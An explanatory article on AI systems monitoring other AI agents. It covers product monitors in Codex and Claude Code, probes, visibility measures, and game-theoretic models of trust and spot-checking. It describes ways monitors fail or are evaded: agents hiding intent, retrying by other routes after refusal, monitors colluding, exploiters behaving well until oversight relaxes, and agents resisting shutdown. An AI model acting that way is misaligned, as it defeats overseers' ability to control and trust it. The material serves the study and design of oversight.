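# Surveillance versus trust in the oversight of AI agent societies

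## What it means for AI to monitor AI

AI monitoring of AI means using one AI system to examine what another does, and to raise an alarm or stop an action when something looks wrong. Two widely used programming tools already work this way. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that OpenAI added to its coding tool Codex in April 2026. A comparable check became the default on several subscription plans of Anthropic's Claude Code in August, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). In both products, a second AI system now gives approvals that a person used to give. Researchers and regulators are considering the same arrangement for much larger populations of AI systems that trade and share work across company boundaries, a use that is much more contested.

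### Agents, systems and societies

An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions through tools with limited supervision. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, describes a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. The language model does the planning. Ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns the model's text into real commands and feeds the results back. The harness is a natural place for a monitor because it can also hold a command until someone approves it.

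Suppose a bakery runs a purchasing agent that checks the flour stock every night, compares offers and places orders. A paying agent matches invoices to orders and releases the money. The wholesaler's agent quotes prices and promises delivery dates. Together they form a multi-agent system, a group of agents that exchange messages, share tasks or act on the same resources. What each agent does depends on the others. If the wholesaler's agent invoices too many sacks and the purchasing agent confirms the number, the paying agent will pay for flour that never arrives, even though it followed its instructions.

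The bakery cannot oversee all three equally. As Reid and colleagues point out, an organisation fully controls the links among its own agents, governs a link to a partner only through a contract or a platform's terms, and may have no control over an agent on the open web.

An AI agent society is a multi-agent system large and lasting enough for its members to form relations, norms or institutions. Thousands of purchasing and supplier's agents on one marketplace might qualify if there are records of who delivered late and prices settle into custom, but three agents ordering flour would not. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition, which requires many agents in sustained contact that are bound by common rules, make their own decisions, and pursue their own or their users' objectives even against the interest of the system. A planner,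 an executor and a reviewer that write software together do not meet this definition because they serve a single goal, and conventional trading algorithms do not meet it because they execute fixed strategies. Lee and colleagues hold that no full AI agent society exists yet. Even on Moltbook, a social network for agents, outsiders cannot tell how much of the activity comes from the agents' own decisions and how much from the people who prompt them. Most evidence about agent societies therefore comes from systems that meet only part of the definition.

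### What a monitor observes, and when

A monitor is a person, program or AI system that examines an agent's actions, messages or reasoning and may raise an alarm or block an action. Surveillance is continuous, broad monitoring, whether or not it is justified. Trust means checking an agent less because of its record. Spot-checking, which examines a random share of actions, falls between the two.

An agent's actions are the most obvious thing to observe. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier (a model that sorts cases into categories, here "allow" and "block") that receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. The designers removed the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive rationalisation could not sway the verdict, and they removed the text that tools return because attackers can plant instructions in it. The drawback is that if the agent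 cancels a job the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked the name up or invented it.

Messages between agents need their own check. An agent that receives a task from another agent treats it as if the user had sent it, so an unauthorised task looks authorised from that point on. Anthropic therefore runs its classifier when one agent hands work to another and again when the result comes back. In the bakery, a monitor that watched only the paying agent would find nothing odd in the purchasing agent's instruction to settle an invoice at once.

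Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. This chain of thought can reveal a plan that the model's actions do not. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. However, *Monitoring Monitorability* acknowledges that the chain of thought does not represent the model's full computation and may not be faithful to it.

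A monitor can read a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, as well as the text itself. A probe is a small classifier that engineers train on those numbers. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, which is a check on users' prompts rather than on agents' actions. They chose probes because a second language model of similar capability could double the cost of every exchange, whereas a probe adds very little, since the first model computes the activations anyway. Error was lowest when the probe decided the clear cases and a language model judged the uncertain 8%, though the margins of error were wide. Existing kinds of probe trained on short texts did badly on long ones, so the team designed new kinds. The new probes did little against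 attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

What a monitor can do depends on when it checks an action, and Codex has some actions checked before they run. Most of its commands run in a sandbox, a restricted area in which the agent can edit only certain files and has no network access. When a command has to reach outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the user's intent, the security policy and the likely impact, then approves or denies it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox without this review, and the reviewer examined the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after three it stopped and asked the user. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that a model that hides its intent could do harm inside the sandbox or submit a request that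 looks benign.

A monitor that follows a task while it runs can detect patterns that no single command shows. Chetan Arora, a software researcher at Monash University, told The Indian Express that when an agent is refused and tries again by another route, the system should treat it as a red flag. Claude Code has a crude version of this rule, which returns the matter to the user after three denials in a row or twenty in a session. Other responses include pausing the agent and revoking its access to a tool.

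Once a task is over, a monitor can only reconstruct and report what happened, which can be a large job. OpenAI is using AI to sift 50 petabytes of data about recent incidents with its agents, and The Indian Express puts the cost at more than $500,000 a day.

### Three measures of visibility

Codex and Claude Code check one user's agent at a time. Banks, regulators and trading partners need broader information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) calls this information visibility. The paper assesses three measures for providing it, mainly for agents run by a deployer, the company or other body that runs an agent for its users. The deployer already has access to all of the agent's inputs and outputs.

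An agent identifier shows the other party to an interaction that an AI agent is involved. When the bakery's paying agent orders a transfer, the deployer could attach an identifier for the bank to read. The least intrusive form reveals only that some agent took part. A more intrusive form identifies the specific agent and includes an "agent card", which might list the user, the goal the user set, the tools the agent can use and any previous incidents. Someone also has to decide whether only the bank may read the identifier, or the wholesaler and other agents as well.

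Real-time monitoring examines activity as it happens, to flag or filter it. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because the decision has to be immediate. Chan's summary post for the paper *Visibility into AI Agents* gives the example of payments above a certain amount, which could wait for the user's review. Such monitoring need not store anything. A chat service can delete an abusive message without keeping the conversation, and some cloud providers offer business customers live checks for abuse with no logs. Enforcing a spending cap requires only a little data about one agent. Detecting collusion, which is cooperation between agents (or between a monitor and an agent) against the interests of those they serve, is far more intrusive because the monitor has to combine the activity of many agents and establish which of them dealt with each other.

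Activity logs keep selected inputs and outputs for later study. A deployer can record summaries or samples, or it can record every action along with the agent's reasoning and its use of memory. Logs may have to be kept after the agent is retired, because some harms take years to appear. Bias in a hiring agent, for instance, may become apparent only when someone compares many companies' decisions over years. More detailed logs cost more and raise privacy risks. Chan and colleagues warn that information about agents that act for people may amount to information about those people. They would allow more data to be collected for riskier activities, but they do not call for immediate adoption.

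None of this monitoring covers every agent. A bank receives only the requests that agents send to it, and a user who runs a downloaded agent on private hardware bypasses the deployer.

### Where human review falls short

People could in principle do all this checking themselves, but speed is one obstacle. Reid and colleagues observe that a failure can spread through a system of agents faster than a person can intervene, and that procedures for referring problems to people at human pace get overwhelmed. In the bakery, the purchasing agent could confirm many faulty orders and the paying agent could pay for them before a manager opened the first alert.

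Volume also matters, because actions and messages multiply with the number of agents. In an early post on reading models' reasoning, OpenAI judged that manual monitoring of agents "almost certainly won't scale" and gave the example of a person faced with more than 10,000 lines of complex code.

People who keep reviewing an agent's requests tend to stop reading them. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission requests, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many click through by reflex. That figure is weak evidence on its own, because most commands are harmless and OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests that reach it. Better evidence comes from a controlled study in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused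 it, while the automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The company was testing and promoting its own product, and the testers worked in a staged environment. People might look harder when their own code is at stake. The decline over the session is harder to attribute to these limits, since it compares testers in the same artificial setting. Human judgement seems to hold up better on larger, less frequent questions. When Claude Code submits a whole plan for approval, users reject it 39% of the time.

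Even an attentive reviewer who checks actions one at a time would miss patterns that exist only across many agents. If forty suppliers' agents raise prices in step, they may be colluding, even though each increase alone would look like ordinary business. Chan and colleagues suggest correlated price movements as a possible indicator of collusion. Agents can also cause harm without coordinating, as when many move money at the same moment. Arora described the same problem with reviewing agents individually to The Indian Express when discussing the July 2026 breach of the AI platform Hugging Face, in which roughly 700 OpenAI agents took part and none looked suspicious on its own. When agents belong to different companies, each company may hold only part of the record.

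### Errors and disputes

Machine monitors make mistakes too. The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that a monitor wrongly flags. The base rate is the share of all actions that are bad. Correlated failure occurs when several monitors err on the same case more often than independent monitors would.

Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4% for a classifier run on 10,000 real commands from its employees. The classifier missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though there were only 52 of those. The share of alarms that are false depends on how common bad actions are. If ten actions in 10,000 were bad, a monitor with these rates would catch about eight of them and raise about 40 false alarms, so about five in six alarms would be false. A second monitor might help, but less than one would expect if it runs on the same underlying model.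 Reid and colleagues note that one flaw in a specification recurs in every agent that runs on it, and this presumably applies to monitors too.

Researchers disagree about whether machine monitors work well enough to rely on, especially against agents that adapt to them. Even if a monitor catches offenders, constant checking might leave the other agents less cooperative, or more careful to cheat where the monitor does not reach. Monitoring can also expose people who may never have agreed to it. The bakery's logs, for example, would hold its wholesaler's prices and the names of its staff. The monitor also needs oversight, because it is itself an AI system that an attacker can mislead and that might collude with the agents it checks.

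## Arguments of principle for and against machine monitors

The usual case for machine monitors starts from the limits of human oversight. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) makes this case by comparing AI agents with the human agents that lawyers and economists have long studied, such as employees, brokers and company directors. In that literature, the person who hands over a task, called the principal, usually knows less about the work than the agent does, and finding out costs money. If a company hires an outside engineer because nobody on its staff understands the job, nobody on its staff can tell whether the engineer met the safety standards. Some conduct is impossible for any observer to assess. For example, there may be no standard yet for judging an investment adviser's decision.

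### The argument from scale

Kolt argues that people delegate work to AI agents because the agents do it faster, in greater volume or better than people can. A person who supervised every step would have to keep up with the agent and understand what it was doing. If the agent is faster or better, the supervisor either falls behind or slows the agent down until delegating brings no benefit. Kolt concludes that human oversight is not an adequate solution on its own, and considers using other AI agents as monitors, which he calls a promising but potentially perilous direction. The legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price, whom Kolt quotes, see a similar difficulty in asking people to check systems built to outperform them.

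The premises are plausible, and the falling catch rate of Anthropic's testers fits them. But they show only that people cannot check everything, not that machines can. A machine monitor helps if checking an action is easier than choosing it, which is often the case. Comparing an invoice with a delivery note is much easier than negotiating a flour contract, so a fairly simple monitor could catch the bakery's wholesaler billing for too many sacks. But a monitor able to judge whether the purchasing agent should have signed a two-year contract at today's price would need roughly the agent's own abilities, and would be about as hard to oversee. The argument from scale is therefore most convincing for clear rules that someone has to apply many times, and least convincing for difficult judgements.

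The argument also holds only if someone has to watch closely. A principal could instead delegate less, check a random sample of actions, or restrict what the agent can do. The argument therefore supports only the conditional claim that anyone who wants to check every action of many fast agents will need machines to do it.

### Kolt's objections

One of Kolt's three objections to this solution is that monitoring agents are open to the same risks as the agents they watch. Kolt describes AI agents as brittle, vulnerable to attack and liable to act unpredictably, and a monitor built on a language model can have all of these faults. How much this matters depends on how often the monitor and the agent fail on the same cases, which only tests of actual monitors can show.

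Kolt also worries that if a monitor makes people more willing to rely on AI agents for important work, its failures will do more damage. Suppose the bakery lets its purchasing agent place orders of up to $500 with no monitor. The owner then installs a monitor that misses 17% of bad orders, the miss rate Anthropic measured for its own classifier, and raises the limit to $5,000. The average loss from a bad order at the limit rises from $500 to $850 (17% of $5,000). If the number of bad orders stays the same, the owner loses more than before once the limit rises about sixfold. The danger is greater if thousands of businesses have raised their limits because of the same monitor, since an attacker who finds a case the monitor misses can exploit it against all of them.

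Finally, Kolt points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. This is true of a log or an alarm, but less so of the reviewer in Codex, which prevents whatever it refuses. If a monitor only reports, someone has to act on the report, and Kolt argues that the usual responses do not suit AI agents. Shutting down an agent that does important work may be expensive, and a capable agent might resist. Fines and prison would not deter a system that does not value money or freedom. Developers could build an agent to value them, but caring about its own money would give it a conflict of interest with its user, and caring about its own freedom would give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

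Human agents often cause harm because they lack the motivation to serve the principal. Kolt thinks AI agents often cause harm because they lack competence. A customer-service agent that misstates a company's refund policy, for example, is making a mistake rather than being disloyal. People who know that someone is watching may behave better even if the watcher never intervenes. But being watched will not improve an agent that is already doing its best, so the monitor has to stop the error or help repair it.

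### Who guards the guardians

If an agent needs a monitor because it might misbehave, and the monitor is itself an agent that might misbehave, then the monitor needs a monitor too, and so on without end. Because the number of monitors is finite, the chain must stop at one that nobody watches, and everything below that monitor depends on it.

The problem is much older than AI. The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards that a husband set over his wife. A character in Plato's *Republic* thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard at all. Hurwicz (2007) took up the question in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* He shared the economics prize for mechanism design, the study of rules under which people pursuing their own interests still produce the intended result.

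Hurwicz distinguishes the game that the rule-makers intended from the "true game", which also includes illegal moves. He rejects the claim, which economists sometimes make, that a Nash equilibrium enforces itself because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. That claim compares only legal strategies. A guard who cannot gain from any permitted change may still gain a great deal from a bribe. Enforcement succeeds when breaking the rules is less attractive than keeping them.

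The regress follows only if nothing but another guard can deter a guard from cheating, and Hurwicz gives several examples of other deterrents. Some car parks have devices that slash the tyres of drivers who leave by the wrong exit, and these need no guard. Some people, whom Hurwicz calls intervenors, have ethical standards that rule out corruption and enough power or respect to discourage it in others. Voters can remove a supervisor who tolerates corrupt officials, even though the same officials police the voters. Ambition can help too. In one case, members of an agency took bribes and passed a share to their supervisors, until higher judicial officials ran a sting operation that advanced their careers.

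Hurwicz describes his evidence as "casual empiricism". It supports the modest conclusion that an endless chain of dishonest guardians, though logically possible, is not inevitable.

Most of these examples have rough counterparts among AI systems. The sandbox around Codex resembles the device in the car park, since it blocks a command whatever the agent's motives. An intervenor would be a monitor that developers had trained to be honest and allowed to block actions, though they would have to test whether a given model deserves that role. Deployers and users resemble voters if they can replace a monitor and have some way to learn that it has failed. A counterpart to ambition is harder to find, because a model has no career to advance, although the company that sells it has a reputation to protect.

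Hurwicz also imagines a circle of guards. Guard 1 watches the treasure and guard 3, guard 2 watches guard 1, and guard 3 watches guard 2. He says this works if "watching" makes the guards truthful, which is a large assumption. If the three agree to share the treasure, none has a reason to report the others. Hurwicz observes elsewhere in the lecture that a normally law-abiding player may see no advantage in obeying the rules when everyone else is breaking them, and the same would apply to an honest guard in this circle. Three AI monitors built on the same model might all overlook the same theft even without an agreement.

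### When peers have a reason to watch

*Monitoring Agents with Other Agents* (Varian, 1989) examines when peers will watch one another honestly. It starts from the premise that agents may easily get information about one another that would be expensive for the principal to collect. Its example is the Grameen Bank, which made small loans in Bangladeshi villages where moneylenders might charge 150% interest a year. Loans averaged $70, so an outside bank could not afford to investigate every borrower. Grameen therefore had borrowers form groups of about five who guaranteed one another's loans. Two members borrowed first, two more could apply if those two repaid, and the fifth came last. The bank recovered 98% of its loans, compared with 30% to 40% for conventional lenders in the country. Peer monitoring does not fully explain this difference, since members also helped one another pay when they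 were in genuine difficulty.

Varian gives a simple model of how these groups form. A good borrower turns a loan of 1 into V, which is more than 1, and a bad borrower turns it into nothing. The bank can identify a borrower's type through an interview that costs K, but if K is greater than V − 1, the interview costs more than the loan can earn. So the bank asks borrowers to apply as a group, interviews one of them at random, and lends to the whole group only if that borrower is good. Borrowers who can recognise one another's type will then admit only good members. One interview covers n loans, so the scheme is profitable if n(V − 1) is greater than K.

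A bad borrower might try to bribe the way in. Since the loan would produce nothing anyway, the bad borrower can offer all of it to the n good members, or 1/n each. If they accept, the group has n + 1 members. The bank interviews the bad one with probability 1/(n + 1), and then nobody gets a loan. Otherwise each good member gains V − 1 from the loan and 1/n from the bribe. A member who refuses the bribe is sure of V − 1. Refusing is therefore better when

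n/(n + 1) × (V − 1 + 1/n) < V − 1

which simplifies to V > 2. The members keep the bad borrower out only if each of their own projects more than doubles the money invested.

Lending in turn makes honesty easier to sustain. Each member has an even chance of being behind the bad borrower in the queue, and a member who is keeps the bribe but never receives a loan. The condition for refusing the bribe becomes V − 1 > 2/(n + 2). With four good members, V has to exceed only about 1.33, and the threshold approaches 1 as the group grows.

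In this model, the regress ends at the bank, which still has to interview one borrower, and everyone's loan depends on that interview. The peers make one reliable check much more effective than it would otherwise be, but the system still needs that check.

Hurwicz and Varian together suggest three conditions that mutual monitoring must meet to stop the regress. The peers must be able to judge one another more easily than the principal could. Each must stand to lose more if a peer turns out to be bad than that peer could offer for silence. Someone outside the group must also make at least occasional checks that work and have consequences.

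AI agents are often well placed to judge one another. The bakery's paying agent already receives the purchasing agent's messages and could compare them with the invoices with little extra work. Giving an agent something to lose is much harder, for the reasons Kolt gives. A marketplace could place the risk on companies instead. It could admit suppliers in groups, audit one supplier's agent at random, and suspend the whole group if that agent had cheated. The suppliers would then have a reason to vet one another's agents. However, honest companies would sometimes be suspended because a partner's agent cheated, and companies that know one another well enough to vet each other's agents could also collude more easily. Varian finds a related danger, that the principal is worse off when agents insure one another against outcomes the principal can also observe.

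Varian also compares a monitor that makes the desired action a dollar cheaper for the agent with one that makes the alternative a dollar more expensive. The principal does better with the first, because it makes the agent more willing both to choose the desired action and to take the job. In the bakery, a helpful monitor of this kind might return a faulty order with the quantity corrected instead of merely counting it against the agent. The bakery's own software cannot turn the job down, so the recruitment advantage does not apply to it. The advantage does apply to the wholesaler, who can leave the marketplace if the checks become too burdensome.

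### Does monitoring destroy trust or create it?

Schneier (2023), in *AI and Trust*, argues that surveillance can produce social trust, although some people object to surveillance because they see it as the opposite of trust. Social trust is confidence that strangers will behave reliably and predictably, whatever their motives. It differs from interpersonal trust, which is confidence in someone's intentions, as between friends, and is supported by morals and reputation. Laws and security technologies support social trust, which works for much larger groups. A later version of the essay, also titled *AI and Trust* (Schneier, 2025), says that these systems "compel us to act trustworthy".

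Schneier uses Uber as an example. Driving a taxi used to be one of the most dangerous jobs in the country, but an Uber driver and a passenger who have never met can now both expect a safe trip, because the app keeps them under constant surveillance and has them rate each other. He reasons that social trust is confidence in reliable behaviour, so surveillance creates social trust by making strangers behave reliably.

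The conclusion follows, but the example is weak evidence that surveillance makes people reliable. Schneier gives no figures on attacks before and after Uber. Drivers may be safer simply because they carry less cash or because their passengers cannot stay anonymous. Schneier also treats reputation as part of interpersonal trust, yet Uber's star ratings are a form of reputation that works between strangers. He acknowledges that social trust has drawbacks too, since systems of rules can embed bias and mostly take little account of context. A monitor that penalised every late delivery might mark down a wholesaler cut off by snow, whereas a baker who had known the wholesaler for years would excuse the delay.

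Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) argue in *Trust and control* that control excludes trust only in the strict sense of relying on a partner's own willingness and competence. Someone who adds a control no longer relies on those alone. Handing over a task requires a broader, "global" trust, and controls and guarantees can supply enough of it when strict trust falls short.

Suppose the bakery's owner lets the paying agent settle invoices only because a monitor holds every payment above $500. Schneier would call this social trust. Castelfranchi and Falcone would say that the owner has too little strict trust in the agent but enough global trust to delegate. If trust means checking a partner less because of its record, the owner doesn't trust the agent until a good record leads to fewer checks. These descriptions are compatible, and none implies that the bakery will lose more or less money. To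 this extent, the dispute over whether monitoring destroys trust is about what the word "trust" means.

But part of the disagreement is about facts. Castelfranchi and Falcone point out that control requires trust in the controller. Controllers may not deserve that trust. Schneier warns that companies' AI services may be "double agents" that appear to work for the user while serving their corporate owners. A monitor run by such a company could do the same. Schneier therefore wants governments to regulate the organisations that control AI, with penalties large enough to change their behaviour.

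Castelfranchi and Falcone also hold that control can make a partner either more or less reliable, depending on the circumstances. They distinguish control that tries to prevent violations or mistakes by influencing the partner from control that limits the damage afterwards. A monitor that reverses wrong payments helps regardless of how the paying agent reacts, but one meant to discourage them works only if the agent responds to being watched, and a bad response could make matters worse.

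### Hard and soft security

Researchers on multi-agent systems faced a practical version of this choice in the 1990s. *Simulated Social Control for Secure Internet Commerce* (Rasmusson and Jansson, 1996) contrasted hard and soft security. Hard security uses barriers such as passwords and access control, which keep unauthorised parties out but give no protection once someone gets past them. Soft security assumes that some participants will be malicious and relies on the others to recognise and avoid them, for example by their reputation, so no central authority has to decide who may take part.

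A wholesaler with a valid password can pass every access check and still bill for flour it never delivered. A reputation system can deal with that wholesaler, but only after the first offence. Reputation systems also depend on lasting identities, and an AI agent with a bad record can start again under a new name in seconds unless an identifier ties it to its deployer.

Reputation works partly by deterrence, and Kolt doubts that AI agents will be sensitive to it. But others can also use reputation to decide which agents to avoid, and this works even if an agent does not care what anyone thinks of it.

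Machine monitors do not fit neatly under either surveillance or trust. The reviewer in Codex checks an action before it runs, as an access control does, but it decides by judgement and will sometimes be wrong. A monitor that reports on past conduct provides the evidence on which reputations are based. If many trading partners used the same monitor's reports, one false alarm could damage an agent's reputation with all of them.

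### The hidden costs of control

Among people, control can reduce the effort it is meant to secure. Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, tested this with students in Zurich. One participant, the agent, received 120 points and decided how many to give to another, the principal, who had none. The principal received two points for each point the agent gave. The principal could first set a minimum or let the agent give any amount. Agents stated what they would give in each case before learning which the principal had chosen. The pairs were anonymous and played once.

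Agents gave an average of 17.5 points when the principal imposed a minimum of 10, and 23.0 when the principal could have imposed it but didn't. When the available minimum was 5, the averages were 12.2 and 25.1. When it was 20, control no longer left principals clearly worse off, because it guaranteed them a larger amount. Most principals seem to have expected agents to react this way, and 71% of those who could impose a minimum of 10 chose not to. Many agents said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust. Agents gave more when the experimenters imposed the minimum of 10, which suggests they were reacting to the principal's choice and not just to the limit.

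The size of the effect is uncertain. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the versions with the two lower minimums four times, with 476 participants in all. They found hidden costs again, but these were usually too small to cancel the benefit of the minimum.

The result applies to machine monitors only if an AI agent notices the control, takes it as a sign of distrust, becomes less willing to cooperate, and has enough freedom to do less. An agent may well notice a monitor if its instructions mention one or if a command is refused, and many agents have considerable freedom in how they carry out a task. The middle two conditions are doubtful, because the students had feelings about how the principal treated them, and the experiment does not show that a language model has anything comparable. A model trained on human writing might imitate an offended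 worker, but researchers would have to test that on AI agents.

The experiment also did not involve surveillance. Control meant a limit on the agent's choice, and the principal learned how much the agent had given with or without that limit. Even among people, then, the result applies more to minimum standards and spending caps than to surveillance.

It applies more directly to people who work with AI agents. An employee who learns that a monitor reads every instruction given to the purchasing agent can take offence and put in less effort, much as the students did. If the comparison with the experimenters' minimum holds outside the laboratory, a marketplace rule that covers every supplier should cause less resentment than a monitor that one owner chose to install.

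## Mathematical models of trust and checking

If trust means checking a partner less because of its record, researchers can calculate when trust is beneficial. Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) do this in *Disentangling trust from cooperation* using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when agents copy others who do well. They define trust as reduced monitoring because an outsider can count an agent's checks but can't easily observe what the agent thinks of its partner. The definition also separates trust from cooperation, since an agent can cooperate with a partner it checks every time.

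### The game and its strategies

Two agents interact over many rounds, and in every round each chooses to cooperate or defect. The wholesaler might cooperate by delivering good flour, and the bakery by paying in full. If both cooperate, each receives a payoff R. If both defect, each receives P. If only one defects, the defector receives T (for temptation) and the cooperator receives S (the "sucker's payoff").

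Perret and colleagues set R to 1 and P to 0, then vary T and S. When T is above 1 and S is below 0, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which a player scores higher in any single round by defecting, whatever the partner does. Repeating the game can change this, because the partner may retaliate later. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability. At 98%, it lasts 50 rounds on average.

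Most models of this kind assume that agents learn what their partners did for free. Here an agent must pay a monitoring cost, ε, to find out. The bakery, for instance, would have to weigh the sacks and test the flour. The model has five strategies:

| Strategy | What it does | When it checks |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Unconditional defector | Always defects | Never |
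| Constant checker (tit-for-tat) | Cooperates first, then copies the partner's last action | Every round |
| Truster (trust-based cooperation) | Plays tit-for-tat until the partner's cooperative actions outnumber its defections by a threshold θ, then cooperates unless a check reveals a defection | Every round until the threshold, then with probability p |
| Exploiter (trust-based defection) | Cooperates until the threshold, then always defects | Every round until the threshold |

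If a truster discovers a defection after the threshold, it returns to tit-for-tat for the rest of the game. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight.

An agent's fitness is its average payoff across the partners it might meet. Occasionally, an agent compares its fitness with another's and may copy the other's strategy. Copying is more likely when the other agent is fitter. In the main settings, an agent copies an equally fit one half the time, and one that earns a full point more per round only about 52.5% of the time. Very rarely, an agent tries a strategy that nobody else is using. The population of 100 settles on a single strategy between these trials, so the "frequency" of trusters in the results is the share of time when the whole population consists of trusters.

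### A worked example

One example is a 50-round prisoner's dilemma with R = 1, P = 0, T = 1.5 and S = −1, a monitoring cost of 0.1 per check and a threshold of five rounds. Two constant checkers cooperate throughout and check every round, so each earns 0.90 a round. Two trusters with p = 0.1 each check in the first five rounds and an average of 4.5 times in the other 45. Each earns 1 − (9.5 × 0.1)/50, or about 0.98 a round.

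An exploiter that meets a truster earns, on average per round,

[θ(1 − ε) + T × (1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ))/p] / r

where r is the number of rounds. The first term covers the five rounds in which the exploiter cooperates and checks, earning 0.9 each time. The fraction (1 − (1 − p)^(r − θ))/p is the average number of rounds in which it can defect against a cooperating truster, including the round in which a check exposes it. After that, both defect and the exploiter earns nothing.

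With p = 0.1, the fraction is about 9.9 rounds, and the exploiter earns (4.5 + 14.9)/50, or about 0.39. With p = 0.01, the fraction is about 36.4 rounds, and the exploiter earns about 1.18, which is more than honest cooperation can earn.

| Chance of a spot check | Each of two trusters | Exploiter against a truster | Truster against an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.98 | 0.39 | −0.18 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 1.18 | −0.65 |

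Trust is therefore worthwhile only if spot checks are frequent enough. The exploiter needs about 30 undetected rounds at 1.5 points each to match 45 honest rounds at about 1 point each. It gets that many if the truster checks less than about 2% of the time. If T rises to 2, this threshold rises to about 3.6%.

Cutting the checking rate from 10% to 1% saves an honest pair less than 0.01 points a round, but it triples what an exploiter can earn. A bakery with an honest wholesaler would notice the small saving but see no sign that an exploiter could now earn more.

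Agents in the example also have an incentive to stop checking altogether. An unconditional cooperator that interacts with trusters earns 1.00, slightly more than they do, because it benefits from their good behaviour without giving up any payoff to check on them. If enough agents copy it, defectors can spread.

### Where trust helps most and least

For most of their results, Perret and colleagues used a threshold of three rounds, spot checks in 25% of rounds and a monitoring cost of 0.25. They compared populations with and without the truster and exploiter strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, adding both strategies increased cooperation at every monitoring cost they tried. Trusters did best at intermediate costs, while unconditional defectors were most common at high ones. The increase in cooperation was greatest when the temptation to defect was strong, because cooperation then depends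 on agents that check, and agents that always check incur the monitoring cost every round.

Trust helped least in the stag hunt, a game in which T is below 1, so nobody gains by defecting against a cooperator. The only risk is cooperating alone, as when two companies' agents must both switch to a new invoice format for either to benefit. Agents that check can get cooperation started. Unconditional cooperators, which never check, then take over, so trusters add little.

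When agents made accidental errors, the trust-based strategies increased cooperation even in the stag hunt. Suppose the wholesaler's agent miscounts and sends one sack too few. A constant checker notices and retaliates, its partner retaliates in turn, and the two can lose many rounds of cooperation over one mistake. A truster with p = 0.1 overlooks nine in ten of these mistakes. In the prisoner's dilemma, the trust-based strategies helped most when about 2% to 3% of actions were errors. However, more errors made trusters less common and unconditional defectors more common.

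Using an earlier version of the model, Han, Perret and Powers found in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines* (2020) that trust could also reduce cooperation. This happened when the monitoring cost was low and trusters rarely checked, because constant checkers would have kept exploiters out. High stakes were also dangerous when the relationship was short. With 20 rounds and payoffs a thousand times larger, exploiters were by far the most common strategy. The monitoring cost stayed the same, so the saving from trust was tiny compared with the possible loss from a single defection. Trusters did well at high stakes only when the relationship lasted longer.

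People seem to behave somewhat like trusters. Perret and colleagues cite an experiment with a repeated investment game in which participants checked less when checking cost money, and less often in later rounds. Finding out whether language-model agents do the same would require experiments on those agents.

### When a check finds a cheat

The exploiter scores only 0.39 partly because it keeps defecting after a check exposes it. The truster never trusts it again, but if the exploiter went back to cooperating, tit-for-tat would retaliate for only one round, and then the two could cooperate until the end.

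With p = 0.1, such an exploiter defects for about ten rounds and gains half a point more in each than it would by being honest, or about 5 points in total. It then loses 2 points in the round of retaliation, because it earns −1 instead of 1. Over the whole game it averages about 1.05 points a round, which is more than honest trusters earn with each other. The truster could prevent this by checking more than one round in four, or by refusing to cooperate for more than three further rounds after retaliating, which would cancel the rest of the exploiter's gain. How often the truster must check therefore depends on what happens to an agent that fails a check.

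Perret and colleagues acknowledge that real partners can regain trust, which might allow more cooperation in the long run but also more exploitation. They suggest that exploiters might fail because they would have to cooperate for a long time before they could cheat again. In the example, though, requiring a longer period of good behaviour would make this cheating rarer but still profitable, with a net gain of about 3 points per episode. Withholding cooperation for a while works better than demanding a longer clean record.

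An exploiter gains even more from cheating if it can find a new partner under a new name. It could average 1.3 points per round by scoring 0.9 for five rounds and 1.5 for about ten, then leaving. Even constant checking would not remove this advantage, because every new name allows at least one defection, so spot checks cannot replace lasting identifiers.

Han and colleagues point out that the model assumes the worst case for the truster, because the exploiter knows exactly when its partner's trust begins. An exploiter that had to guess might defect too early, while its partner was still checking every round. A truster would therefore be wise not to reveal when it will start checking less often.

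### Checks that make mistakes

Han and colleagues assume that a truster who puts enough resources into a check always learns the truth, but real monitors miss some violations. If each check missed 17% of defections at random, the rate at which Anthropic's classifier missed real cases of overstepping, spot checks on 10% of rounds would catch as many defections as perfect checks on 8.3%. The stubborn exploiter's payoff would rise only from 0.39 to about 0.44, and slightly more frequent checks would make up the difference.

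A consistent blind spot is much worse. If the monitor never recognises a particular kind of poor flour, an exploiter that delivers only that kind earns 1.44 a round however often the bakery checks. The formula fails here because it assumes that each check is an independent chance to catch the defection.

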